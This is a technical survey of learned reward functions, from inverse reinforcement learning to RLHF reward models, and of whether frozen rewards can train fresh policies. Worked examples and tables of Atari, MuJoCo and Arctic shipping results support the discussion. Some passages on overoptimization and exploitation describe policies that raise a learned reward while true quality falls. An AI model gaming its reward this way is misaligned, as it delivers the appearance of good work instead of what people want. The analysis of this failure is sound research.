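# Learned rewards under fresh optimization, from inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF reward models

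## Learned rewards and the policies trained on them

A learned reward is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to human demonstrations or preferences and then use to score an AI system's behavior. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on learned rewards, and most of the agents played well while the researchers kept updating the reward during training. When they stopped updating the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch, those agents played far worse in three of the nine games, even as their scores on the learned reward rose.

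A reward learned alongside one policy may encode the corrections that policy needed more than it encodes what people want. The extent to which this happens affects whether the reward can be reused to train other policies. It also matters for overoptimization, a better-known problem in language-model training in which the learned reward keeps rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall, though the two may or may not be the same failure. A new policy trained on a learned reward can also do better than the original policy. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, a new agent trained on one frozen reward reached its destination in 59% of episodes, compared with 4% for the policy trained alongside that reward.

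From here on, the true reward means what people actually want or, in an experiment, the known score that stands in for it, such as the game score in Atari. The in-loop policy is the one that was being trained while the reward was fitted, and its behavior supplied data for the fit. A frozen reward no longer changes. A fresh policy had no part in fitting the reward and trains on it after the freeze. In a retraining test, researchers freeze a reward, train a fresh policy on it and measure that policy by the true reward.

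### Policies, returns and missing rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. In an Atari game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the action is a joystick move. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model in the same terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment only appends the token to the text. Many methods simplify this by treating the whole response as a single action.

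The reward is a number assigned to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return. This works well when someone can write the reward down, as with the score of a game. The helpfulness of an answer is hard to write down, so Sun and van der Schaar treat language generation as a decision problem in which only the reward function is missing.

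Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. It also identified a difficulty that the field still faces, which is that many rewards fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because all policies then do equally well. Choosing one reward requires a further rule, and the paper's rule was to prefer rewards that separate the demonstrated policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives.

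Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from people's judgments of behavior, rather than from examples of behavior as IRL does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied RLHF to Atari games and simulated robots, with three processes running at once. The policy acts and learns from the current learned reward, a person picks the better clip from pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior, and the reward network updates to fit the choices collected so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

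Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual RLHF recipe for language models in three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimizing the language model with RL against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and RL on tasks with checkable answers. It remains the main tool where quality is a matter of preference and no checker exists.

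### The two formulas

Turning choices into a reward requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

A and B are two clips or two responses to the same prompt, exp is the exponential function, and R is the learned reward, summed over the steps of a clip or given once for a whole response. The predicted chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. Fitting the reward means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

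Only differences between scores count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The formula also doesn't directly constrain the scores of behavior that never appeared in a comparison, so the network has to extrapolate them, and they may or may not be accurate. Coverage is the extent to which the data represents the behavior a policy could produce. A policy that trains hard on the reward can end up behaving in ways well outside what the data covers.

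Developers of language models therefore tend to hold the policy near its starting point. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the standard objective in a form equivalent to this one:

J(π) = E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. E is the average over prompts x and π's responses y, and r(x, y) is the learned reward of a response. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over π's responses of the natural log of the ratio of π's probability to π₀'s. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π₀.

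This objective has an exact solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive in a survey of the statistics of RLHF:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the starting policy with every response reweighted by its reward. With β at 1, a one-point advantage multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7. With β at 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. An error of one point in the reward gets exactly the same multiplication as a real difference of one point, so a low β is a bet on the reward being accurate.

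### Two kinds of frozen reward

"Frozen reward" covers two rather different objects, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

Ordinary RLHF fits the reward once. Developers sample responses from the starting model, collect comparisons, fit the reward, and freeze it before training the policy, so there is no in-loop policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls this offline RLHF and uses it as a baseline. In that baseline, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters wrote all the response pairs, up to 200,000 simulated human choices were used to fit the reward, and the policy started from the same Gemma model. Because the policy begins as a copy of the model whose outputs the raters compared, the data covers the start of training well but may not cover the end at all.

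IRL and online preference learning fit the reward jointly with a policy, and developers freeze the reward, if at all, when that policy has finished training. The Atari rewards were fitted this way. Asghari and colleagues' online method updates both the reward and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, always using the latest policy's responses. With an added rule for choosing informative comparisons, the method matched the 200,000-label baseline with fewer than 20,000 labels. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human labeler in all of these runs. Gauthier and colleagues report that leading alignment pipelines have moved toward iterative RLHF, in which developers periodically retrain the reward model on the current policy's outputs.

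Researchers have applied IRL to language models in the same way. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a judge model to estimate the probability that an answer came from a reference set and not from the current generator. That probability is the generator's only reward for a well-formed answer. The judge keeps training as the generator improves, partly because a policy's outputs can drift beyond the data that a fixed reward model was trained on.

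Periodic RLHF, as Asghari and colleagues call it, falls in between. Every 400 batches, they collect comparisons on the newest policy's responses, refit the reward from its initial parameters on all the comparisons so far, and restart the policy from the original checkpoint. Each restarted policy learns from a reward that earlier policies' outputs helped to shape, so each round is close to a retraining test.

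Ibarz and colleagues found that training an agent on a reward already fitted jointly with an agent did not give significantly better results than training reward and agent together in any of the nine games. They had reasoned that a fully trained reward should make a game easier to learn. This seems plausible because the reward's data includes good play as well as clumsy early play.

### What counts as a fresh optimizer

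Retraining tests also differ in the policy they start from. In games and simulated robotics, the fresh policy usually starts from random weights, so it first behaves in ways that the in-loop policy abandoned early in training. Comparisons of such behavior may make up only a small fraction of the data used to train the reward.

Language-model developers begin a new run from a pretrained checkpoint, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to it. The policy is fluent from the first step, and this setup is a milder test of a learned reward than starting from random weights, though the choice of checkpoint still matters a good deal. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also used finished reward models to train a new policy with PPO, a common RL algorithm. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, and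 even reward models with top benchmark scores then often failed to improve the policy.

A third possibility is to make the optimizer stronger by using a larger model or a better algorithm. This case matters most in practice, because next year's model will probably be more capable than the one that helped fit the reward.

Best-of-n selection involves no training. The model writes n answers, the learned reward scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring one. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes this method as a popular alternative to RL fine-tuning. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the reward, but every answer still comes from the unchanged model, so selection can only find errors in the reward that the model's answers would sometimes trigger without selection.

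### Why anyone would reuse a reward

If the in-loop policy behaves well, the simplest course is to keep it and throw the reward away. There are several reasons not to.

The oldest reason for learning a reward rather than a policy comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) traces the field's motivation to the idea that the reward is "the most succinct and transferable description of a task". A policy that copies an expert's movements depends on the conditions in which the expert acted. If the friction of the table or the weight of the object changes, those movements may be wrong, but the goal stays the same.

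Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make this hope precise in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the policy that is optimal for the learned reward in a new environment, and measure how far it falls short of the best possible policy under the expert's true reward. The learned reward's transfer error is the largest shortfall over a set of environments. This is a retraining test with a perfect optimizer. They also explain that a reward can fail this test even when the fitting has no flaw, because demonstrations from one environment only partly determine the reward. If no policy can reach some state in the first environment, the expert's behavior there gives no information about that state's value, and the state may be easy to reach in a new environment. Demonstrations from several sufficiently different environments reduce the problem.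 By choosing the environments well, Villin and colleagues needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against.

Reusing a learned reward also saves human labor. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that preferences convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, and their full schedule took 6,800 labels for each run. If the reward could also train the next agent, the same labels would serve both.

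The last reason is that people can examine a reward. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the learned reward as readable code. Policies trained on that code learned the tasks, although some runs failed until the language model added intermediate rewards to guide learning. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers the objective behind a language model's behavior, and an optional last stage trains a policy on the inferred reward. The audit succeeds if that training run tracks one that uses the true reward. Without such a check, an auditor who reads a reward function learns little about what a policy trained on it would do.

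### Has the method learned a reward at all?

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that a method cannot accurately be said to have learned a reward function if its reward cannot train a new policy. They base this on failed retraining tests, including their own. In their view, such a method is at most a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward network as a training aid. They grant that the failure may not matter to someone who needs a passable policy in the exact training environment. Most papers reported only the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward, so their results could not show whether a method had learned a reward function or only a policy.

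The argument is right about what in-loop performance can establish, but it is less clear what a failed retraining test establishes, because a fresh policy can do badly for two reasons. It may score high on the learned reward and low on the true one, which is exploitation and is evidence against the learned reward. It may also score low on both, in which case the optimizer never found behavior that the learned reward scores highly. The failed runs in *GRACE* look like the second case. A retraining result is hard to interpret without the learned reward's curve, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

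A reward can also pass a retraining test merely by storing the old policy. Liu and colleagues invert the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective to show that, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x). Every policy with a reference model therefore has a reward for which it is optimal, even a policy that learned only a handful of corrections. If a fresh copy of π₀ is trained on that reward with the same β, a perfect optimizer returns the old policy exactly. If β is halved, the optimum squares every ratio between the old policy and π₀, which exaggerates whatever the old policy did more often than π₀, including its mistakes. A retraining test can distinguish a reward from a stored policy only if the fresh run differs from the original in some respect that matters, such as its starting point, optimization strength or environment.

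## How fitting a reward against one policy shapes that reward

Most IRL algorithms alternate between training a policy on the current reward and changing the reward according to how that policy's behavior differs from the expert's. Each change is therefore based on one particular policy. The final reward depends on how the algorithm uses the difference in behavior, which varies across the four main families of algorithm.

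A one-step problem with three actions is enough to compare them. The expert takes A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and never takes C. The learner has only these frequencies and starts from a uniform policy.

### The difference as the reward

The oldest of the four is apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature, so its expected return is the weighted sum of these totals, with the same weights as the reward. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore has the same expected return as the expert whatever the weights are, and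 the learner does not have to recover them.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and measures its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is tiny, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it trains an optimal policy for those weights, adds the policy to its list and finds new weights. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version, which keeps a single running mixture of policies. Each round blends the newest policy into the mixture in the proportion that brings the mixture's feature expectations closest to the expert's. The new weights are then the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's.

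In the three-action problem, with one feature per action, feature expectations equal action frequencies. In the simpler version, the first reward is the expert's frequencies minus the uniform policy's, or 0.27 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.33 for C. The optimal policy for this reward always takes A. The closest mixture of that policy and the uniform one takes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, so the second reward is 0 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.2 for C. Its optimal policy always takes B. The second reward is exactly the correction needed for the mixture, which already takes A often enough, but it is wrong as a description of what the expert wants, because the expert takes A more often than B. The third reward favors A again.

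The algorithm returns a list of policies. A developer can test them and keep a good one, or mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each episode and following it throughout. Abbeel and Ng proved that the right mixture performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, and that the algorithm finds it in a limited number of rounds. They also pointed out that this guarantee rests on matching feature expectations and that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The last reward in the sequence represents only the small gap that remains between the expert and the mixture. No reward can make a 60/40 split between A and B the only optimal behavior, because a pure maximizer is indifferent between them if they score the same and otherwise always takes the better one.

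### Adding the difference to the reward

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many different mixtures match the same feature counts and that nothing in the earlier method chooses among them. Their alternative was a single random policy, described by a probability for every path through the environment:

P(path) = exp( reward of path ) / Z

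A path's probability is exp(reward) divided by Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Fitting the reward means making the expert's paths as probable as possible. The gradient for this objective is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's expected feature counts.

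*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the resulting loop for a later version of the method that handles random environments properly. The loop solves for the best policy under the current reward, moves the reward weights one small step along the gradient, and repeats until the weights stop changing.

In the three-action problem, the first gradient is 0.27 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.33 for C. Apprenticeship learning uses these same numbers as its whole first reward, but here the algorithm adds them to the existing reward. After one full-sized step, the policy takes A 42% of the time, B 35% and C 23%. As the policy approaches the expert, the gradient shrinks to zero, so the reward stops changing but doesn't disappear.

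The final reward is log p_E plus an arbitrary constant, where p_E is the expert's probability of taking each action. With the constant set to zero, A's reward is −0.51 and B's is −0.92. C's reward falls without limit because Z includes C, so any finite reward would give C some probability. The algorithm can therefore learn that C is bad even though the expert's data contain only A and B.

A fresh policy's behavior under this reward depends on how it optimizes. An entropy-regularized learner maximizes the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. With the bonus at its original weight, its best policy is proportional to exp(reward), which reproduces the expert's 60/40 split. Halving that weight raises the share of A to 69%, and a pure maximizer always takes A. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the method treat an expert's suboptimal choices as random mistakes. Always taking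 A is an improvement if B was such a mistake but a failure if the expert wanted variety, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which is true.

The taxi experiment in Ziebart and colleagues' paper shows that such a reward can be useful beyond the behavior it was fitted to. They learned one set of road costs from the trips of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips. Each trip had its own destination, so the planner computed a new route from the same costs. The predicted routes covered 79% of the distance the drivers drove, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route.

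That experiment had a road map, so the learner could account for alternatives that no driver had taken. For a robot in an unfamiliar environment, nobody can add up exp(reward) over all possible paths. Guided cost learning, a sampling version of maximum-entropy IRL, estimates this sum, Z, from the behavior of a policy that it trains at the same time. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) warns that the estimate can be very noisy if the policy misses paths that the current reward scores highly. The paper reduces the problem by mixing the expert's demonstrations into the samples. The demonstrations cover the good paths, but a path that scores high by mistake still adds nothing to the estimate if neither the expert nor the policy takes it.

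### A reward for one policy step

Classic IRL solves a reinforcement learning problem every time it changes the reward, which takes a lot of computation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who only wants to imitate the expert should learn a reward at all. Their method, GAIL, adapts generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce samples and a second, the discriminator, to distinguish them from real data. In GAIL, the policy produces behavior and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from the expert's.

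In each round, the current policy acts in the environment, the discriminator takes one gradient step toward separating the new behavior from the demonstrations, and the policy takes one small step toward behavior that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The reward is −log(1 − D), which rises with D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert produced a given action in a given state. Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the policy produced the action. They call the discriminator a "local cost function", which fits because each version of it guides a single policy step.

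Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had already worked out what the best discriminator is for a fixed opponent. Let p_E and p_π be the probabilities of some state and action under the expert and the policy. Training rewards the discriminator for high values of D on the expert's behavior and low values on the policy's, so this state and action contribute

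p_E · log D + p_π · log(1 − D)

to its objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E / D = p_π / (1 − D), and therefore

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

This is a maximum because both logarithms curve downward. If the expert and the policy produce the behavior equally often, D is 0.5. If neither ever produces it, both terms are zero whatever D is, so the objective does not constrain D there. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined at such points, but a neural network will still output some number.

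The table applies the formula to the three-action problem at three stages. In the second row, the policy has overshot and takes A too often.

| Current policy (A / B / C) | D for A | D for B | D for C | What a pure maximizer would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.643 | 0.545 | 0 | A |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | 0.429 | 0.667 | undetermined | B, or C if its output exceeds 0.667 |
| 60% / 40% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | undetermined | A or B, or C if its output exceeds 0.5 |

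The overshooting policy takes B too rarely, so the discriminator scores B above A. A reward frozen at that point would rank the expert's second choice above the first, as the second reward in apprenticeship learning does.

The problem is worse at convergence, when the in-loop policy matches the expert perfectly. The reward no longer distinguishes A from B, so it doesn't push a fresh policy that starts out uniform toward 60/40. If the network happens to output 0.6 for C, a fresh maximizer takes C every time, although the expert never does. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the fresh policy still takes C 38% of the time.

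The discriminator learned to output zero for C in the first row, but it can lose this after the policy stops taking C, because the data no longer includes C. Each later update for A and B also changes weights that the network uses for C, and no example of C corrects its output. If the in-loop policy tried C even 5% of the time, the best value of D there would again be zero, and a few updates would remove the error. Errors of this kind are tolerable while the loop runs, because a policy that exploits one also supplies the data that corrects it. Once the reward is frozen, new data can no longer correct it.

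### Stationary and non-stationary rewards

In *f-IRL* (2020), Ni, Sikchi and colleagues call a reward stationary if a policy trained on it from scratch to convergence matches the expert. They describe the rewards of adversarial imitation methods as non-stationary, because each version of the discriminator is used for one policy update and the final version can't train a new policy, so practitioners discard it.

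GAIL still works as an imitation method. On most of the simulated robots in Ho and Ermon's experiments, its policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, with every amount of demonstration data they tried. Ho and Ermon also proved that if IRL can use any reward function and runs to completion, entropy-regularized reinforcement learning on its final reward reproduces the expert's behavior exactly. This result seems to conflict with the idea that the learned reward is disposable.

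The difference comes from the entropy bonus in GAIL's objective, which has weight λ. At the optimum, the discriminator's reward has to balance that bonus, so in the three-action problem the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With λ at 0.001, which improved GAIL's results on a simulated robot arm, the gap is about 0.0004, far too small to detect among the errors of a trained network. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all their other tasks, which makes the ideal gap zero as well.

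*f-IRL* shows that the discriminator does not cause the problem. When Ni and colleagues have only samples of the expert's behavior, they train the same kind of discriminator, but they use it to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the policy does. That ratio determines the next change to a separate reward network. As in maximum-entropy IRL, these changes accumulate during training, so the learned reward remains after the changes shrink to zero.

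Researchers now also use discriminators as rewards for language models. For example, Bou and colleagues train a judge to recognize reference answers. The same formula for the best discriminator applies here too.

### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

There is a way to keep the adversarial loop and still end up with a reward. The discriminator's ideal output depends on p_E and p_π, but the learner already knows how likely its own policy is to produce any given behavior. Finn and colleagues therefore proposed writing that probability into the discriminator, so that the network only has to learn the expert's part. For a single choice, the formula is

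D = exp f / (exp f + π)

where π is the policy's known probability of the action and f is the output of the network. The best discriminator has exp f = p_E, whatever the policy is doing. In the three-action problem, f is −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B from the first round to the last. D still falls to 0.5 for both, but only because π changes. The reward to keep is f, which is the maximum-entropy reward again.

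Finn and colleagues worked with the probabilities of whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) found in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this approach learned very poorly in practice because its estimates were too noisy. Their algorithm, AIRL, scores one state and action at a time. The loop is otherwise close to GAIL's. The policy collects trajectories, the discriminator learns to separate them from the expert's, and the policy improves on the reward log D − log(1 − D). With AIRL's form of discriminator, this reward equals f − log π, so training the policy on it is entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

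Scoring single steps has a cost, which appears when the formula for the best discriminator is solved for f:

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

Here π_E(a|s) is the expert's probability of taking action a in state s, and d_E(s) and d_π(s) are how often the expert and the current policy visit the state. The first term depends only on the expert. The second corrects for the current policy by raising the reward of states it visits too rarely and lowering the reward of states it visits too often. This correction disappears once the policy matches the expert, but if training stops before then, some of it remains in the frozen reward. In their introduction, Ni and colleagues group AIRL with the methods whose rewards are useless for new policies, but in their comparison of algorithms they list it among those that recover a stationary reward. Both classifications are defensible, since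 AIRL's reward is stationary at the end of an ideal run but may not be at the end of a real one.

AIRL also does not fully solve the problem of C. If neither the expert nor the policy takes C, no data constrain f there. The entropy bonus helps, because an in-loop policy that fully optimizes f − log π takes every action with a probability proportional to exp f. An error at C large enough to mislead a fresh policy would therefore lead the in-loop policy to take C too, and the next round of data would correct the error. This protection is weaker in a task with many steps. C may come at the end of a sequence of actions that the policy stopped taking long ago, and a policy that improves by small steps may not try that sequence again.

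### Shaping and the advantage function

So far the expert has made only one choice. When choices have consequences, log π_E reflects the environment as well as the expert's preferences, because of an ambiguity in rewards called potential-based shaping.

Suppose that someone assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

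r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and a discounted one for the final state that vanishes in a long enough episode. The policy can't change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also showed that other additions to the reward can change which policy is best, unless something more is known about the environment. For example, a bonus for every step toward a goal, with no matching charge for steps away from it, can make walking in circles the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing the full set of changes to a reward that leave the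 optimal policies as they were.

Rewards that differ only by shaping fit demonstrations of optimal behavior equally well, and plain AIRL learns one of them, the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. In maximum-entropy IRL, the expert's probability of an action is proportional to exp Q, where Q is the expected return after taking it, including future entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms gives the advantage, log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state. If the environment is deterministic, the advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the true reward shaped with V as the potential.

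Suppose a hallway has two doors. The left door leads to a room worth 10 points and the right door to a room worth 4, with no discounting and, for simplicity, no entropy bonus. The hallway is worth 10 because the expert goes left, so the advantage is 0 for going left and −6 for going right. The advantage is an excellent reward in this building because it penalizes a fresh policy at the door for going right, before the policy has seen either room. Fu and colleagues note that shaped rewards can speed up learning in the original environment.

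Now someone swaps the rooms. A reward that depends only on the state and action still gives 0 for the left door and −6 for the right, so a fresh policy goes left and collects 4 points. A reward attached to the rooms would have sent it through the right door. The shaping theorem still holds after the swap, but it requires the potential of the room the policy enters, and the learned reward uses the potential of the room that used to be behind that door. Fu and colleagues saw the same failure in a maze, where rewards that depended on both state and action led new agents along a path that had since been blocked.

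Their remedy was to split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms can absorb the shaping, and g can't encode which action the expert would take because its only input is the state. After training, the developer keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. In random environments with 16 states and four actions, the version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage. The assumption that the true reward depends only on the state is substantial, because a function of a robot's location alone can't express preferences about how the robot gets there, such as how much force it uses.

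The result may also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed AIRL with soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus. They derived an extra term in the recovered reward, proportional to the average log-probability of the imitated policy's next action. This term is zero where the policy is certain of its action and most negative where it is most random, so even a reward that depends only on the state can be affected by the policy. They recommend recovering the reward with PPO, which they treat as having no such bonus, and using soft actor-critic only to train new policies afterward. They also argue that Fu and colleagues' condition on connected states is too weak. In their three-state counterexample, the middle state leads to each of the three with equal probability, and the other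 two are impossible to leave. This example satisfies the condition, but by their analysis AIRL can't recover its true reward.

### The aim, the shaping and the corrections

A co-adapted reward can therefore contain three things. Combining the formulas above shows all of them at once, for single-step AIRL in a deterministic environment whose true reward depends on the state:

f(s, a) = r(s) + [ γV(s′) − V(s) ] + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

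The first term is the aim, which is what the expert wants and what a developer hopes to reuse. The bracket is shaping, which is harmless to a fresh policy in the same environment but can mislead it in a changed one. The last term corrects the mistakes of the policy the reward was fitted against. A fresh policy makes different mistakes, so this term can be wrong for it even if the environment hasn't changed.

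For GAIL, log(D / (1 − D)) is the sum of the same three parts (the aim, the shaping, and the log of the visit ratio) minus log π(a|s). As the policy trained with the discriminator approaches the expert, log π(a|s) approaches the sum of the aim and the shaping and cancels them, while the log of the visit ratio goes to zero. The discriminator therefore contains less information about what the expert wanted as the policy improves.

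The formula is undefined for states that neither the expert nor the latest policy visits, because its last term becomes the logarithm of 0/0. The in-loop policy may have learned to avoid those states through corrections early in training, and the final reward may no longer include those corrections. A fresh policy that starts from random weights is likely to need them.

Rewards fitted to human preferences can also contain all three parts, but the policy influences them differently. A discriminator's labels record who produced the behavior, so the correct label for the same action changes as the policy changes. A person comparing two clips judges what they show, so the policy affects which comparisons people make but not the correct answers. A preference reward therefore need not flatten out as its policy improves. It can still be wrong about C if the policy gave up C before anyone compared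 it with A or B.

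## New policies trained on rewards learned from demonstrations

In theory, maximum-entropy IRL should produce a reward that can train a new policy, GAIL should not, and AIRL should do so only if its own training run succeeds. Retraining tests support parts of this prediction, but in one recent experiment the methods ranked in almost the opposite order.

### Simulated robots in 2020

Ni and colleagues tested retraining in their 2020 work on f-IRL, using four walking or running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each robot, several IRL algorithms learned rewards from a single demonstration by an expert trained on the simulator's own reward. The researchers then froze each learned reward, trained a soft actor-critic agent on it from scratch until the agent converged, and scored the agent by the simulator's reward. In the table, a score of 1 equals the expert's return, and the f-IRL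 scores are averages over the algorithm's three versions.

| Algorithm | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | In-loop | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Fresh | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | In-loop | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | Fresh | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| AIRL | In-loop | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
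| AIRL | Fresh | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

Under maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL, the fresh policies did about as well as the in-loop policies, or better. The largest gain, from 0.54 to 0.79 on Ant, may be noise. The in-loop return on Ant averaged 3,179 over three runs with a standard deviation of 2,721, so one bad run could account for most of the gap. Ni and colleagues give no spread for the fresh policies.

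The setup also favored the fresh policies. The in-loop policy had only ten episodes to adapt to each change in the reward, while the fresh agent could train on a fixed reward for as long as it needed. The reward networks also received only the robot's state, which kept them from recording the expert's actions.

AIRL is the only algorithm in the table whose fresh policy did clearly worse than its in-loop policy, scoring −0.03 on HalfCheetah compared with 0.19. This is weak evidence that co-adaptation spoiled the reward, because the in-loop policy had already failed. Ni and colleagues had rebuilt AIRL around soft actor-critic and could not get it to work on the other three robots despite a lot of tuning. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different RL algorithm, AIRL's in-loop policy slightly outperformed the expert on a version of HalfCheetah (1,840 against 1,811). We also can't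 tell from the true return whether the new agent exploited AIRL's reward or just failed to optimize it.

GAIL is missing from the table. Ni and colleagues claim that a discriminator's reward can't train a new policy, but they did not run this test on GAIL or on f-MAX, a similar method in their comparison. They used those methods' discriminators only in a small navigation task, where an agent starts in one corner of a square room. Reaching the opposite corner gives a reward of 1, and the other two corners give 0.1. Without help, the agent always ends up at one of the 0.1 corners. They added each learned reward to the task's own reward as a shaping potential, and the rewards from f-IRL helped most. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so this experiment measures how much the learned rewards help with exploration, not whether a frozen discriminator can train a policy by itself.

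### Arctic shipping in 2026

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, from August 2026, researchers at Dalhousie University ran the missing test on real demonstrations, the recorded positions of 202 cargo ships and tankers on 3,186 voyages through the Canadian Arctic over nine shipping seasons. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about seven kilometers wide. At each step a ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighboring one, and it has 512 steps to reach its destination. The reward could depend on ice, wind, waves, the ship's characteristics, its location, and the distance and bearing to the destination.

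The researchers froze each learned reward and used it to train a new PPO agent from random weights, without access to the demonstrations. They measured how often the agent reached its destination on voyages by ships excluded from the training data, averaging over the last fifth of training.

The researchers use the name AIRL for a simplified version whose reward is an ordinary discriminator's estimate of the log-odds that a move came from a real ship. PEMIRL adds a hidden context, which it infers for each ship from a few of its voyages. They also tested GAIL, a linear maximum-entropy reward, and the original form of AIRL. The ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds.

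| Frozen reward | Voyages on which the fresh agent arrived |
|---|---|
| Original AIRL, state-only part | 80.9% ± 6.1 |
| GAIL | 61.7% ± 10.6 |
| PEMIRL | 59.2% ± 5.2 |
| Simplified AIRL | 59.1% ± 1.1 |
| PEMIRL, original 2019 code | 35.0% ± 24.0 |
| Linear maximum-entropy reward | 17.5% |
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |

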